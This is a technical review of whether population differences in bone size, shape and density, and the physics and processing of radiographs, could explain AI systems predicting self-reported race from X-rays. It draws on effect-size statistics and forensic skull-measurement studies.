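# Ethnic differences in bone size, shape and density, and whether radiographs reveal them

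## What is being asked, and what a radiograph records of bone

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues showed in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022) that neural networks, which learn patterns from labelled examples, can predict a patient's self-reported race from an X-ray. Radiologists generally consider this task almost impossible and know of no visible sign of a patient's race. One possible explanation for the networks' success is bone, which stands out on X-rays and differs somewhat, on average, between populations.

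That explanation involves three questions that need different evidence. The first is whether group averages differ. Measuring enough people settles this, and a sample of thousands will reliably show even a trivial difference. The second is whether anyone can tell an individual's group from bone, which depends more on how much the groups overlap than on their averages. Men are taller than women on average, but guessing sex from height alone would misclassify many people. Researchers express the overlap as an effect size (the gap between averages divided by the spread within groups) or as an AUC (the chance of correctly ranking a random pair, one from each group). The third is whether the networks use bone, which only experiments on the networks can answer. Bone might hold enough information to sort people while a network relies on fat, muscle or the way a hospital's machine renders the picture.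 It is also possible that no single bone measurement sorts people well and that a network succeeds by combining many weak ones.

### What the labels mean

Nearly all the medical studies group people by self-reported race or ethnicity, meaning the group a person names on a form. In the United States the form usually follows a federal standard maintained by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) describes how the standard's categories have changed. The 1977 version had four races and a separate item for Hispanic origin. In 1997 OMB split Asians from Pacific Islanders and made self-identification the preferred method, though an observer could still choose the category where that was more practical. The 2024 version merges race and ethnicity into one question and adds a Middle Eastern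 or North African category, with a compliance deadline in March 2029. A patient of Lebanese descent who is counted as White in an older hospital dataset may therefore be counted differently in a newer one, even though the skeleton is the same.

OMB's 2024 *Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* describes its seven minimum categories as socio-political constructs, not as an attempt to define race biologically or genetically. Gichoya and colleagues similarly defined race as a social, political and legal construct that combines how others see a person with how that person identifies.

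*Using Population Descriptors in Genetics and Genomics Research* (National Academies, 2023) defines ethnicity as a classification of people by claims of shared heritage, based mostly on perceived cultural similarity, such as in language, religion or food. It also notes that writers often use the word as a polite substitute for race. Bone researchers tend to use it more loosely. *Ethnic Differences in Bone Health* (Zengin, Prentice and Ward, 2015), a review of scanning studies, uses it to cover geography, language, diet, religion, ancestry and physical features together. Its glossary defines "Asian-American" as people of Japanese or Chinese origin and "South-Asian British" as people of Indian, Pakistani or Bangladeshi origin, so a result for one of these groups cannot be applied to the other.

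The National Academies distinguish genealogical ancestry, which is a person's whole family tree, from genetic ancestry, which includes only the ancestors who passed DNA down to that person. The second group is much smaller because most remote ancestors passed on none. A statement about where someone's ancestors lived must also refer to a particular time, because everyone's ancestors lived in Africa if one goes back far enough. Geneticists commonly use "African" or "European" ancestry to mean where a person's ancestors lived about 600 years ago, before European colonial expansion.

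In *Subcontinental Genetic Diversity in the All of Us Research Program*, Gouveia, Meeks and colleagues (2025) examined how well labels and ancestry agree in 230,016 unrelated Americans with sequenced genomes.

| Self-reported group | Largest ancestry component, mean (SD) | Next largest, mean (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Black or African American | African, 82.7% (10.9) | European, 14.3% (9.4) |
| White | European, 90% (5.6) | South Asian, 8.4% (2.9) |
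| Hispanic or Latino | European, 50.0% (19.2) | Native American, 31.4% (22.6) |
| Asian | East Asian, 68.4% (42.8) | South Asian, 24.7% (38.0) |

The spread in the Asian row is very large because the label combines two populations, and most people in it have nearly all their ancestry from one region or the other. Among Black participants, about 1% had at least half their ancestry from Europe, and average African ancestry ranged from 77.3% in California to 85.6% in South Carolina. About 93% of the genetic variance in the sample was within the self-reported groups.

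Racial and ethnic labels still agree well with genetic groupings when people are sorted only into broad groups. *Genetically determined ancestry is more informative than self-reported race* cites a count from the US National Children's Study in which label and genetic group matched for 601 of 608 people. Genetic data work well for this sorting because they combine thousands of small differences, each nearly useless alone. Agreement is weaker for people who identify as Hispanic or multiracial, according to *Race, Ethnicity and Ancestry in Unrelated Transplant Matching*.

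Outside the United States, the word "Black" can describe a different population. Pereira, de Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic Ancestry and Self-Reported "Skin Color/Race" in the Urban Admixed Population*, asked residents of São Paulo for their skin colour or race and then genotyped them. Those who answered Black had a median of 56.1% African and 35.8% European ancestry. So if a bone feature varies with ancestry, the American label is a usable but imprecise proxy for that ancestry, and the Brazilian label is a poorer one. A feature that varies with childhood diet or physical work could also correlate with the label, even if ancestry had no effect on it.

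Forensic anthropologists, who try to identify unknown skeletons, have recently moved to a fourth term, population affinity. A draft of the AAFS Standards Board's *Standard for Population Affinity Estimation in Forensic Anthropology* (2022) defines it as a measure of biological similarity between an individual and a set of reference groups. The board preferred it to "ancestry" because people confuse ancestry with race, and because the reference collections mix social race, nationality and ethnicity. Because a method can only assign a skeleton to a group in its reference data, it will find a nearest match even for someone who belongs to none of those groups. *Population affinity estimation in forensic anthropology*, a review from a South African perspective, describes the approach as well suited to South Africa and the United States, where racism, laws against intermarriage and people's choice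 of partners shaped the populations.

### Size, shape, density and maturity

"Bone differences" can mean several things, which need not occur together. Size is length, width or volume. Shape is proportion, so two thigh bones of different lengths have the same shape if one is a scaled copy of the other. Skeletal geometry covers both size and shape.

Bone density is the amount of mineral per unit of bone, measured by either volume or area. CT can measure volumetric density, the mineral per cubic centimetre of bone. DXA, the standard low-dose bone density scan, reports areal density, the mineral per square centimetre of the bone's projected image. Zengin and colleagues stress that DXA cannot account for the depth of a bone. A bone 10% larger in every direction, of identical material, has an areal density 10% higher. DXA also averages over everything inside the bone's outer surface, so it does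 not distinguish a thick outer wall from a well-filled spongy interior.

Maturity is how far growth has gone. In a child, plates of cartilage near the ends of the long bones appear on an X-ray as dark gaps, which close during the teens. Two children of the same age and height can differ visibly in maturity, which is one reason to keep studies of children separate from studies of adults. The AAFS Standards Board's published *ANSI/ASB Standard 132* does not apply to skeletons whose features are not fully developed.

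### How the image forms

In an ordinary radiograph, X-rays spread from a small spot in the tube, cross the body and strike a flat detector. Tissue removes some of them on the way. For a beam of a single energy, the intensity that arrives along any one straight line is

I = I₀ exp(−∫ μ dx)

where I₀ is the intensity that would arrive with nothing in the way, x is distance along the line, and μ is the attenuation coefficient, roughly the fraction of the beam that each centimetre of tissue removes. The display runs in reverse, so places where little radiation arrived look white.

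The value of μ depends on the material, its density and the energy of the X-rays. NIST, the US standards institute, tabulates it per unit density for the elements and for 48 compounds and mixtures. Bone has a high μ because it is dense and contains heavier atoms. The Particle Data Group's *Atomic and nuclear properties of cortical bone (ICRP)* lists a density of 1.85 grams per cubic centimetre, with 21% calcium and 10% phosphorus by mass. At a typical medical X-ray energy, μ is about 0.6 per centimetre for solid bone and 0.2 for muscle and other soft tissue.

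Because the formula contains only the total along the line, it discards the order and arrangement of what the beam crossed. Take two bones, each in a slice of tissue 1.25 cm thick:

- Bone A is 1 cm thick and solid, with 0.25 cm of soft tissue in front of it. The total is 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65.
- Bone B fills the whole 1.25 cm, but a fifth of its volume is pores that hold soft tissue. The beam again crosses 1 cm of solid bone and 0.25 cm of soft tissue, and the total is again 0.65.

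Bone A is a quarter denser and bone B is a quarter thicker, so both let 52% of the beam through and look equally white. A reader can't tell them apart from this one view, however carefully they read the film. CT can distinguish them because it measures the tissue from many directions and calculates μ at each point.

Soft tissue can likewise appear as bright as bone. By these figures, 3 cm of muscle attenuates the beam as much as 1 cm of solid bone. In a chest X-ray, a line through the spine also crosses the heart or the great vessels, the breastbone and several centimetres of muscle and fat. Cutting off the brightest pixels is therefore not enough to remove bone from a radiograph. Gichoya and colleagues tried this with a cutoff at 60% of brightness, and acknowledged that they had no method for checking whether bone remained.

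Real X-ray beams also contain a mixture of energies, and the body absorbs the lower-energy photons first. Raising the tube voltage raises the average energy of the beam and reduces the contrast between bone and soft tissue, so the same patient looks different at different voltages.

A radiograph shows a bone's outline more reliably than its density, because the bone's edge produces an abrupt change in total X-ray attenuation that stays visible under a good deal of overlying tissue. But the image is larger than the bone, and the enlargement depends on the bone's position. If the tube is at distance D from the detector and the bone is at distance d from the detector, the image is larger by a factor of D/(D − d). With the tube 180 cm away, a common distance for chest films, a rib 5 cm from the detector appears 3% too large and one 15 cm away appears 9% too large. At 100 cm, a distance more typical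 of bedside machines, the same ribs appear 5% and 18% too large. A person with a deep chest or a thick layer of fat has some bones further from the detector, so body build alone can make bones look bigger.

Tilting a bone out of the plane of the detector shortens its image, by about 6% at 20 degrees and 13% at 30 degrees. The neck of the thigh bone is the standard example. Radiographers turn the patient's foot inward to bring the neck parallel to the detector, but a patient with a stiff hip may not be able to turn that far.

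### What processing does to brightness

Software usually processes the detector's readings before a radiologist or a network sees them. It first takes logarithms, which turns the exponential back into the total ∫ μ dx, up to an additive constant. Doubling the exposure then adds the same amount to every pixel. Next the software stretches the result to fill the available range of greys, often from 0 for black to 255 for white.

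Suppose a patient's chest has totals of 1.0 through lung, 2.0 through muscle and 3.0 through the spine. After stretching, these become 0, 128 and 255. A second patient is identical except for a denser spine, with a total of 3.2, so the stretched values are 0, 116 and 255. The spine is as white as before, and the extra mineral shows up only as darker muscle.

So rescaling removes absolute brightness but leaves some relative information, which a program could in principle recover by comparing spine with muscle. The result would be ambiguous, though, because a third patient with an ordinary spine and slightly less muscle, at 1.91, produces the same three greys. Commercial systems usually also sharpen edges and adjust contrast separately in different parts of the picture, which further weakens the link between grey level and amount of bone.

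### Which bones appear in which picture

| X-ray | Bones it shows | What overlaps them |
|---|---|---|
| Chest, from the front or back | Ribs, collarbones, shoulder blades, thoracic spine, often the tops of the upper arm bones | Heart, great vessels, breast tissue, muscle, fat; the breastbone lies over the spine |
| Hand | The 27 bones of the hand and wrist, the ends of the two forearm bones | A thin layer of soft tissue |
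| Neck, from the side | The seven neck vertebrae, the base of the skull, part of the jaw | Soft tissue of the neck; the shoulders often cover the lowest vertebrae |
| Hip or pelvis | Pelvis, sacrum, the head, neck and upper shaft of the thigh bone | Thick muscle and fat, bowel |
| Skull | Braincase, face, jaw, teeth | In a side view, the left and right halves lie over each other |

The hand gives the clearest view of bone and, in children, of maturity, while the chest gives one of the most cluttered. Yet the three chest collections that Gichoya and colleagues used held more than 220,000 images each, compared with 691 images of the hand and about 10,000 of the neck. Forensic anthropologists have worked most on the skull, and bone density researchers on the hip and spine, but Gichoya and colleagues had no hip or skull X-rays. A well-established difference in the shape of the face therefore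 bears only indirectly on what a network could find in a chest X-ray, which does not show the face.

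## How large a difference must be before it can be detected

Published studies of bone more often stress whether a difference is statistically significant than how far the groups overlap. A significant difference is one that chance would rarely produce if the groups had the same average, and it depends on the number of people as well as on the gap. With n people in each group, the usual test statistic is roughly

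z = d √(n/2)

where d, the effect size, is the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. By convention, a result counts as significant once z passes 1.96.

Suppose one group is 1.4 mm taller than another on average, and heights within each group have a standard deviation of 7 cm. Then d is 0.02. With 100 people per group, z is 0.14, and the difference is not statistically significant. With 100,000 per group, z is 4.5, a result that chance would produce less than once in 100,000 tries. Yet the two groups' heights still overlap almost completely. If you pick one person from each group, the one from the taller group is taller 50.6% of the time. A small study can also miss a much larger difference. With 20 people per group, a d of 0.5, which is 25 times as large, gives a z of only 1.6, which is not significant.

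*Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* explains that more observations make the estimated averages more precise but don't change the spread of individuals, and so don't change how much the groups overlap. To know whether a measurement sorts people, a reader therefore needs d, which can be calculated from the averages and standard deviations in most papers. Some papers give the standard error instead, which is the standard deviation divided by √n. Mistaking the standard error for the standard deviation in a study with 100 people per group makes d ten times too large.

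The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested calling a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, and many papers still use these labels. Del Giudice (2022), in *Measuring Sex Differences and Similarities*, notes that Cohen offered them only as rough guesses for planning studies when nothing better was known. With a "large" d of 0.8, one can assign about 66% of people to the correct group, compared with 50% by guessing.

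### From effect size to AUC

If the measurement follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with the same standard deviation σ in both groups, d determines the AUC, the chance of ranking a random pair correctly:

1. Draw one person from each group and subtract the lower group's score from the higher group's. On average the result is the gap between the groups, dσ.
2. Both people vary, each with variance σ², so the result has variance 2σ² and standard deviation σ√2.
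3. The person from the higher group wins whenever the result is above zero. Zero lies dσ/(σ√2), or d/√2, standard deviations below the average result.

This gives

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, derive the same formula. Del Giudice lists two companions to it: the curves overlap by 2Φ(−d/2), and a cutoff halfway between the averages classifies a fraction Φ(d/2) of people correctly if the groups are equally large.

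| d | AUC | Overlap of the two curves | Correct guesses, equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 92% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 69% | 66% |
| 1.0 | 0.76 | 62% | 69% |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 45% | 77% |
| 2.0 | 0.92 | 32% | 84% |
| 2.66 | 0.97 | 18% | 91% |
| 3.0 | 0.98 | 13% | 93% |

The share of correct guesses depends on the mix of patients. If 90% of patients belong to one group, guessing that group every time is right 90% of the time without any measurement. The AUC does not change with the mix, so it is better for comparing datasets.

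For comparison, Del Giudice cites an average d of 1.63 for the height difference between men and women across countries. With a difference that large, the AUC is 0.88, and guessing sex from height alone is wrong for about one person in five.

Inverting the formula gives d = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUC). An AUC of 0.97, within the range that Gichoya and colleagues' networks reached, requires a d of about 2.66. A single bone measurement would have to differ between the two groups by 1.6 times as much as height differs between the sexes, measured in standard deviations. The required d rises steeply as the AUC approaches 1, from 1.81 at an AUC of 0.90 to 3.29 at 0.99.

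### Combining many measurements

Measurements that each separate two groups poorly can separate them well when combined. According to Del Giudice, for example, men and women differ in facial features such as mouth width and forehead height mostly by a d below 1, but the combined separation is about 3.2, and people can tell sex from photographs more than 95% of the time.

The combined separation is the Mahalanobis distance, D. Biological anthropologists use it widely, as *Tracing Human Diversity in South America's Southern Cone* notes, because it takes account of how measurements vary together. Its definition is

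D² = δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ

Here δ lists the difference between the group averages for each measurement, and δᵀ is the same list written as a row. Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each measurement varies within the groups and how closely each pair varies together. Multiplying by its inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives less weight to noisy measurements and avoids counting the same information twice. With one measurement, D equals d. For normal groups that share the same Σ, D converts to an AUC by the same formula, Φ(D/√2) (Thompson, 2026, *How Much Data is Enough?*).

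If the measurements are independent within each group, D² is the sum of the squared d values. When k such measurements, each with a d of 0.5, are added in units of their standard deviations, the gap between the group means is 0.5k. The standard deviation of the total is only √k, because high values on some measurements offset low values on others, so D is 0.5√k. An AUC of 0.97 requires a D of 2.66, which takes at least 29 of these measurements. It would take eight measurements if each had a d of 1, and 177 if each had a d of 0.2.

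Bones are not independent, though. People with long thigh bones tend to have long shin bones, and large people tend to have large bones generally. Suppose that every pair of measurements has the same correlation ρ within the groups, and that one group is higher on all of them by the same d. The variance of the total is now k + k(k − 1)ρ, and

D = d √( k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) )

As k grows, this approaches d/√ρ but never exceeds it. Adding measurements averages out the variation specific to each one and leaves the variation they share.

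| Correlation between measurements | D from 29 measurements of d 0.5 | AUC | Highest possible D, however many measurements | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.69 | 0.97 | No limit | 1 |
| 0.05 | 1.74 | 0.89 | 2.24 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 1.38 | 0.84 | 1.58 | 0.87 |
| 0.2 | 1.05 | 0.77 | 1.12 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

In this example, even a modest correlation of 0.2 limits the AUC to 0.79, and any correlation above about 0.035 keeps it below 0.97. A long list of small bone differences that all run in one direction is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks, because it may be largely one difference in body size measured many times.

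Medical researchers who combine blood tests have run into the same problem. *Prospects for developing an accurate diagnostic biomarker panel for low prevalence cancers* modelled a panel of 40 markers for pancreatic cancer, with the false alarm rate held at 1%. The panel detected at least 99% of cancers if the markers were uncorrelated, 94% if their average correlation was 0.05, and 84% if it was 0.15. Pinsky and Zhu (2011), in *Building Multi-Marker Algorithms for Disease Prediction*, examined a real case in which 27 additional markers for ovarian cancer, many of them good predictors on their own, added little to the main one.

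### Differences in opposite directions

Correlation can also help. For two measurements with effect sizes d₁ and d₂, the general formula reduces to one that Fan and colleagues (2010), in *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space*, analyse:

D² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²)

The length and width of a bone might have a correlation of 0.8 within each group. If one group's bones are both longer and wider, each by a d of 0.5, then D is 0.53, barely more than the 0.5 for length alone. If they are longer by 0.5 but narrower by 0.5, D is 1.58. The AUC is 0.65 in the first case and 0.87 in the second, although the measurements and the sizes of the differences are the same.

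This is because, within either group, longer bones are usually also wider. A long, narrow bone is an exception, so its length and width together are a better guide to its group than either is alone. Subtracting standardised width from standardised length gives a gap between the groups of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, while the shared variation in size largely cancels, leaving a standard deviation of only 0.63. The groups therefore differ by 1 / 0.63 = 1.58 standard deviations.

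A ratio of length to width works in much the same way. Anthropologists extend the idea by dividing each measurement of a skull by the geometric mean of all of them. *Indian Craniometric Variability and Affinities* uses this step to remove size before comparing shapes, and attributes about 70% of human skull variation to shape.

A measurement can help distinguish the groups even if they do not differ on it. In the example above, suppose the groups differ in length by 0.5 but have equal widths. Width alone cannot distinguish the groups, but adding it to length raises D from 0.5 to 0.83 because it indicates how much of a bone's length is due to general size. Correlation can also raise D when two differences are in the same direction, if they are unequal enough. With effect sizes of 1 and 0.3, D is 1.04 at zero correlation, falls to 1.00 at a correlation of 0.3, and reaches 1.30 at 0.8.

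In *On the Performance of the Linear Discriminant Function* (1964), the statistician William Cochran examined 12 well-known examples and found that most of the correlations between measurements made it harder to separate the groups. Performance was fairly predictable from the strength of each measurement and the average correlation, but Cochran showed that no mathematical rule guarantees this. Effect sizes are therefore not enough to determine how well a set of measurements can separate groups without the correlations between them.

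### Measurement error, magnification and tilt

Random error in measuring leaves the average gap between groups about the same but widens the spread within them, so d shrinks. The standard formula, given in *A standard for test reliability in group research*, is

observed d = true d × √reliability

where reliability is the share of the measured variance that reflects real differences between people. A true d of 1 becomes 0.95 at a reliability of 90%, 0.84 at 70% and 0.71 at 50%.

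An error that affects everyone equally does not have this effect. *Non-differential measurement error does not always bias diagnostic likelihood ratios* found in simulations that adding random variation lowered the AUC, while a constant shift made little or no difference. On radiographs, tilting every patient's bone by the same angle would not change d, but tilts that differ between patients would reduce it. Suppose bone lengths within a group have a standard deviation of 5% of the average, and tilts range evenly from 0 to 30 degrees. The tilts add a scatter of about 4%, which lowers a true d of 0.5 to 0.38. Magnification that varies between patients by a similar amount has a similar effect.

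Magnification can also create a difference if one group's bones lie further from the detector on average, or if its patients are more often X-rayed at the bedside. With the same 5% spread, an average difference in magnification of 2.5% would produce a d of about 0.5 between groups with identical skeletons. A ratio of two lengths on the same bone avoids this problem because magnification enlarges both equally.

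Ratios are more vulnerable than single measurements to errors that affect each measurement separately. In the example of the long, narrow bone, lowering the reliability of length and width from 100% to 70% cuts each d by 16% but cuts D by 44%, from 1.58 to 0.89. D falls further because a ratio cancels most of the variation that length and width share but not their independent errors.

### Why a network can use cues that readers miss

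A cue with a d of 0.1 is useless to a person. Its AUC is 0.53, and anyone who relied on it would be right 52% of the time. It would also be hard to discover, because a comparison of 100 patients from each group would have a 24% chance of showing the difference in the wrong direction. With 10,000 per group, the comparison would almost certainly show the correct direction.

Thompson explains how sample size affects methods that combine many cues. A small sample reliably reveals only the strongest patterns. A larger one makes weaker patterns usable too, so accuracy rises even though the biology is unchanged. For instance, 708 independent cues, each with a d of 0.1, would together give an AUC of 0.97 if weighted optimally. A simple program that estimates each weight from examples would reach an AUC of about 0.72 on new patients after training on 20 people per group, 0.86 after 100, 0.96 after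 1,000 and 0.97 after 10,000. An image can therefore contain a great deal of information about race even when a radiologist sees no sign of it.

But correlation between cues limits networks too. If those 708 cues all pointed the same way and had an average correlation of 0.01, D could not exceed 1 and the AUC could not exceed 0.76. Weak cues in bone could produce an AUC of 0.97 only if many of them were nearly independent, or differed between groups in ways that did not follow the usual correlations between measurements.

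Combining many measurements also makes it easy to find a separation that isn't real, because chance differences between two samples add to D just as true differences do. If two populations did not differ at all, 29 measurements on 50 skeletons per group would still yield a D of about 1.3 and an apparent AUC of 0.82, according to a standard correction formula that Del Giudice gives. Del Giudice's rule of thumb is to have at least 100 cases per measurement, though even this can leave a noticeable bias when the true D is small. Testing a method on people whose data were not used to build it also guards against mistaking chance differences for real ones.

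### Where the normal model fails

Few real measurements follow a bell curve exactly. Austin and Steyerberg tested their formulas on simulated data and found them very accurate for normally distributed measurements up to an AUC of 0.8 or 0.9, with the largest errors for strongly skewed ones. They also tested the formulas on 9,298 heart attack patients in Ontario, using age to predict death within 30 days. The actual AUC was 0.759. The formula that allows for unequal spreads gave 0.760, and the one that assumes equal spreads gave 0.790. Anyone with the raw data can calculate the AUC without assuming a bell curve or equal spreads, by counting the pairs in which the member of one group scores higher. *Not normal*, a simulation study of skewed data, describes this method alongside the formula.

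Unequal spread matters more when the averages are close. If two groups have the same average but one has twice the standard deviation, d is zero and the formula gives an AUC of 0.5. Yet extreme values, high or low, come mostly from the more variable group, and a rule that assigned them to that group would classify 66% of people correctly. With several measurements, the best boundary between such groups is curved, and D no longer determines the accuracy. *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures* (Das and Geisler, 2020) provides software for calculating the accuracy in these cases.

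A group may also combine different populations, as the American category "Asian" combines East Asians and South Asians. If one of these populations averages above a third group on some bone measurement and the other averages below it, the combined average may show no difference from the third group, even though the measurement can still partly distinguish individuals.

When the measurements are normally distributed in each group and the groups share the same covariance matrix, D limits how accurately any method can tell the groups apart from those measurements. Otherwise, a flexible method such as a neural network may do better, because it can use combinations of measurements that a weighted sum misses. A network given the whole image could also do better than a D calculated from 20 skull or rib measurements suggests, because the image contains bone contours that nobody measured.

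## Measurements of skulls and limb bones in skeletal collections

Forensic anthropologists were classifying skeletons by race long before neural networks were trained on X-rays. Police ask them to help identify unknown remains, and missing-person reports usually list a race. Anthropologists can measure a dry bone from every side, so their results show how much information bone contains under far better conditions than a radiograph offers. Cunha and Ubelaker (2019), in *Evaluation of ancestry from human skeletal remains*, report that anthropologists unanimously regard the skull, especially the middle of the face, as the most informative part of the skeleton.

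### From landmarks to measurements

Craniometry, the measurement of skulls, starts from landmarks, which are points that a trained observer can find on any intact skull. Nasion is the point at the top of the nose where the nasal bones meet the forehead. Basion is on the underside of the skull, at the front edge of the hole for the spinal cord, and prosthion is on the upper jaw between the two front teeth. Anthropologists measure the straight-line distances between landmarks with calipers. Comparing the distance from basion to prosthion with the distance from basion to nasion shows how far the jaws project.

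Many laboratories now use a 3D digitiser, a jointed arm with a pointed tip. The anthropologist touches each landmark with the tip, and the device records the landmark's coordinates. Software can then calculate the distance between any two landmarks, including distances that are hard to measure with calipers. It can also compare shapes directly with Procrustes analysis. To leave only differences in shape, the program moves every skull's set of points to a common centre, scales all the sets to the same size, and rotates them until matching points lie as close together as possible.

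Some features, such as the sharpness of the lower edge of the nasal opening, are easier to judge by eye than to measure. An observer scores them by comparing the skull with standard drawings. Cunha and Ubelaker consider such scores richer than measurements but less objective, since one observer may call a nasal bridge medium and another call it projecting. The anthropologist Joseph Hefner reduced this problem by defining 11 traits and their grades precisely. A neural network that Hefner and Stephen Ousley trained on such scores classified 88% of skulls correctly as African, White or Hispanic American, according to *Population affinity estimation in forensic anthropology*.

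According to the same review, CT measurements usually agree with measurements of dry bones to within 1–3%. Results from skeletal collections should therefore apply to bones inside a body, at least when a scan shows them in three dimensions.

### How a program assigns a skull to a group

The best-known program for this work is FORDISC, which Ousley and Richard Jantz released in 1993. It accepts up to 34 measurements of the skull and 39 of the rest of the skeleton. Its method, discriminant analysis, has five steps:

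1. The user enters the measurements of the unknown skull and selects the reference groups to compare it with, such as Black and White American men.
2. The program calculates the average of each measurement in each group. It also calculates one covariance matrix, Σ, for the variation within the groups.
3. For each group, it calculates the squared Mahalanobis distance between the skull and the group's average, D² = (x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m), where x lists the skull's measurements and m lists the averages.
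4. It assigns the skull to the group with the smallest distance.
5. It converts the distances into two kinds of probability.

The posterior probability is the chance that the skull belongs to a group, assuming it belongs to one of the groups the user selected. If the selected groups were equally likely beforehand, it equals exp(−D²/2) for that group divided by the sum of exp(−D²/2) over all the selected groups. The typicality probability is the fraction of the group's members that would lie at least as far from its average as the skull does.

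Suppose a skull with 10 measurements has a D² of 4 from group A and 8 from group B. The posterior probability that it belongs to A is 88%, and it would be typical of A, since about 95% of A's members would lie further from the group's average. If the D² values were 40 and 44, the posterior probability would still be 88%, because it depends only on the difference between them. But fewer than one in 50,000 members of A would lie that far from the average, so the skull probably belongs to neither group or was measured wrongly.

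The 88% also depends on A and B being equally likely to begin with. If only 10% of the missing people in the area belong to group A, the probability that the skull came from group A falls to 45%.

In *Identification of a decedent in a 103-year-old homicide case*, FORDISC compared 33 measurements of bones below the skull with those of Black and White men and women. White men were the closest group, with a posterior probability of 0.919, but the typicality probability was 0.01 or less. Reddish-brown hair on the remains had already suggested that the person was White. The bones alone would have been weak evidence, because a skeleton that unusual for the closest group could have come from a population outside the four.

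CranID, which the anthropologist Richard Wright created in 1992, compares 29 measurements of an unknown skull with those of 3,163 skulls in 74 samples from around the world. It runs a discriminant analysis and a nearest-neighbour analysis, which finds the individual skulls most like the unknown one and shows which samples they came from. The second method does not depend on a group's average representing its members well. *Population affinity estimation in forensic anthropology* puts CranID's accuracy in validation studies at 39–48%.

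To estimate accuracy fairly, researchers usually leave out one skull at a time, rebuild the formula from the others and then classify the skull they left out, so that it doesn't influence its own classification. The estimate is still too high if they first picked the measurements that worked best in the whole sample and did not repeat that selection each time.

### How accurately skull measurements sort people

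In *Understanding Race and Human Variation*, Ousley, Jantz and Freid (2009) used skull measurements to classify more than 350 Black and White Americans by race. All were born in the 20th century and had identified their own race. Two measurements, the distances from basion to nasion and from basion to prosthion, classified about 80% correctly. Seven measurements, chosen by a stepwise search, classified 95% correctly, and 19 classified 97%. The seven covered the projection of the jaws, the height and breadth of the braincase, and the dimensions of the nose, palate and eye sockets.

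For two groups of equal size, 97% correct classification corresponds to a D of about 3.8, well above the 2.66 needed for an AUC of 0.97. The skull therefore contains more than enough information to explain performance like the networks', if a network could extract that information as clearly as these measurements do.

The other comparisons by Ousley and colleagues show that this accuracy is not special to race.

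| Groups compared | Measurements | Correct | Expected by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and White American men | 19 | 97% | 50% |
| Black, White, Chinese and Native American men | 25 | 96% | 25% |
| Black, White, Japanese and Native American men | 25 | 84% | 25% |
| Japanese, Chinese and Vietnamese men | 25 | 80% | 33% |
| Men from northern and southern Japan | 18 | 89% | 50% |
| Arikara and Sioux women | 7 | 87% | 50% |

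Replacing Chinese with Japanese men lowered the accuracy by 12 points because the program often confused Black and Japanese men. Northern and southern Japanese, whom an American form would put in one category, were easier to separate than Japanese, Chinese and Vietnamese, although sorting into three groups leaves more room for error than sorting into two. The Japanese regional samples totaled only 105 skulls, so sampling error alone makes the 89% accuracy uncertain by about 6 points either way.

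These Japanese skulls came from the collection of measurements that the Harvard anthropologist William Howells made between 1965 and 1980. It covers 2,504 skulls from 28 populations, and because Howells took all the measurements himself, differences between observers can't create false differences between groups. Ousley and colleagues tried to identify which of the populations each male skull came from. They got 50% right using 10 measurements and 74% using 24, compared with about 4% by guessing. With 24 measurements, they placed 89% in a population from the right region of the world.

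The skulls of Europeans and sub-Saharan Africans were the easiest to tell apart. Among six samples, three from each region, the program assigned 82% of skulls to the right sample and 98% to the right continent. It could also distinguish the three European samples, from Norway, Austria and Hungary, classifying 73% of skulls correctly with a standard set of measurements and 85% with the best set.

*Ancestry estimation in South Africa using craniometrics and geometric morphometrics* compared the skulls of 158 Black, 112 White and 107 Coloured South Africans. In South Africa, "Coloured" is an official category for a population with African, European and Asian ancestors. Using 18 coordinates from a Procrustes analysis, the study classified 89% of the skulls correctly, compared with 33% by guessing. The relative positions of landmarks separated the groups better than simple distances did. This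 is a good result for a comparison that includes a mixed population. *Forensic skeletal and molecular anthropology face to face* reports that a program called AncesTrees classified 93% of skulls correctly in its standard version but only 48–70% in a highly mixed group.

*Global patterns of the cranial form of modern human populations* compared 3D scans of 342 skulls from 148 ethnic groups and found differences in the braincase as well as the face. Overall skull size varied most, with notably small skulls in South Asia. The ratio of the braincase's length to its breadth varied second most, with long, narrow braincases in Africa and rounder ones in Northeast Asia. The study also found distinctive forward-projecting cheekbones in Northeast Asia and a compact upper jaw in Europe.

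### Why most variation lies within groups

In 1972 the geneticist Richard Lewontin found that about 85% of human genetic variation lay within local populations, 8% between populations of the same region and 6% between regions. John Relethford later applied the same kind of analysis to Howells's skulls, and Ousley and colleagues describe his results as similar to Lewontin's. *Global Geometric Morphometric Analyses of the Human Pelvis* also reports that skull measurements follow the same general pattern.

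Some anthropologists have concluded from these figures that nobody can reliably classify individuals. This does not follow, because the figures describe one gene or measurement at a time, and a classifier combines many. For a single measurement and two equally large groups, the share of variance between the groups is

d² / (d² + 4)

If 6% of the variance in a measurement lies between groups, d is about 0.5. One such measurement classifies 60% of people correctly, but 29 independent ones would classify 91% correctly. The geneticist Anthony Edwards made this argument about Lewontin's data in 2003, saying that Lewontin's figures are right for each gene separately but that groups overlap less when many genes are considered together.

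Ousley and colleagues showed the same thing with 375 skulls of Black and White American men. They used a program to divide the skulls into two clusters by 19 measurements, without entering the men's race. One cluster contained 86% of the White men and the other 89% of the Black men, yet the difference between the clusters accounted for only 11% of the total variation. The program looks for the division that accounts for the most variation, so dividing the skulls by race could hardly account for more.

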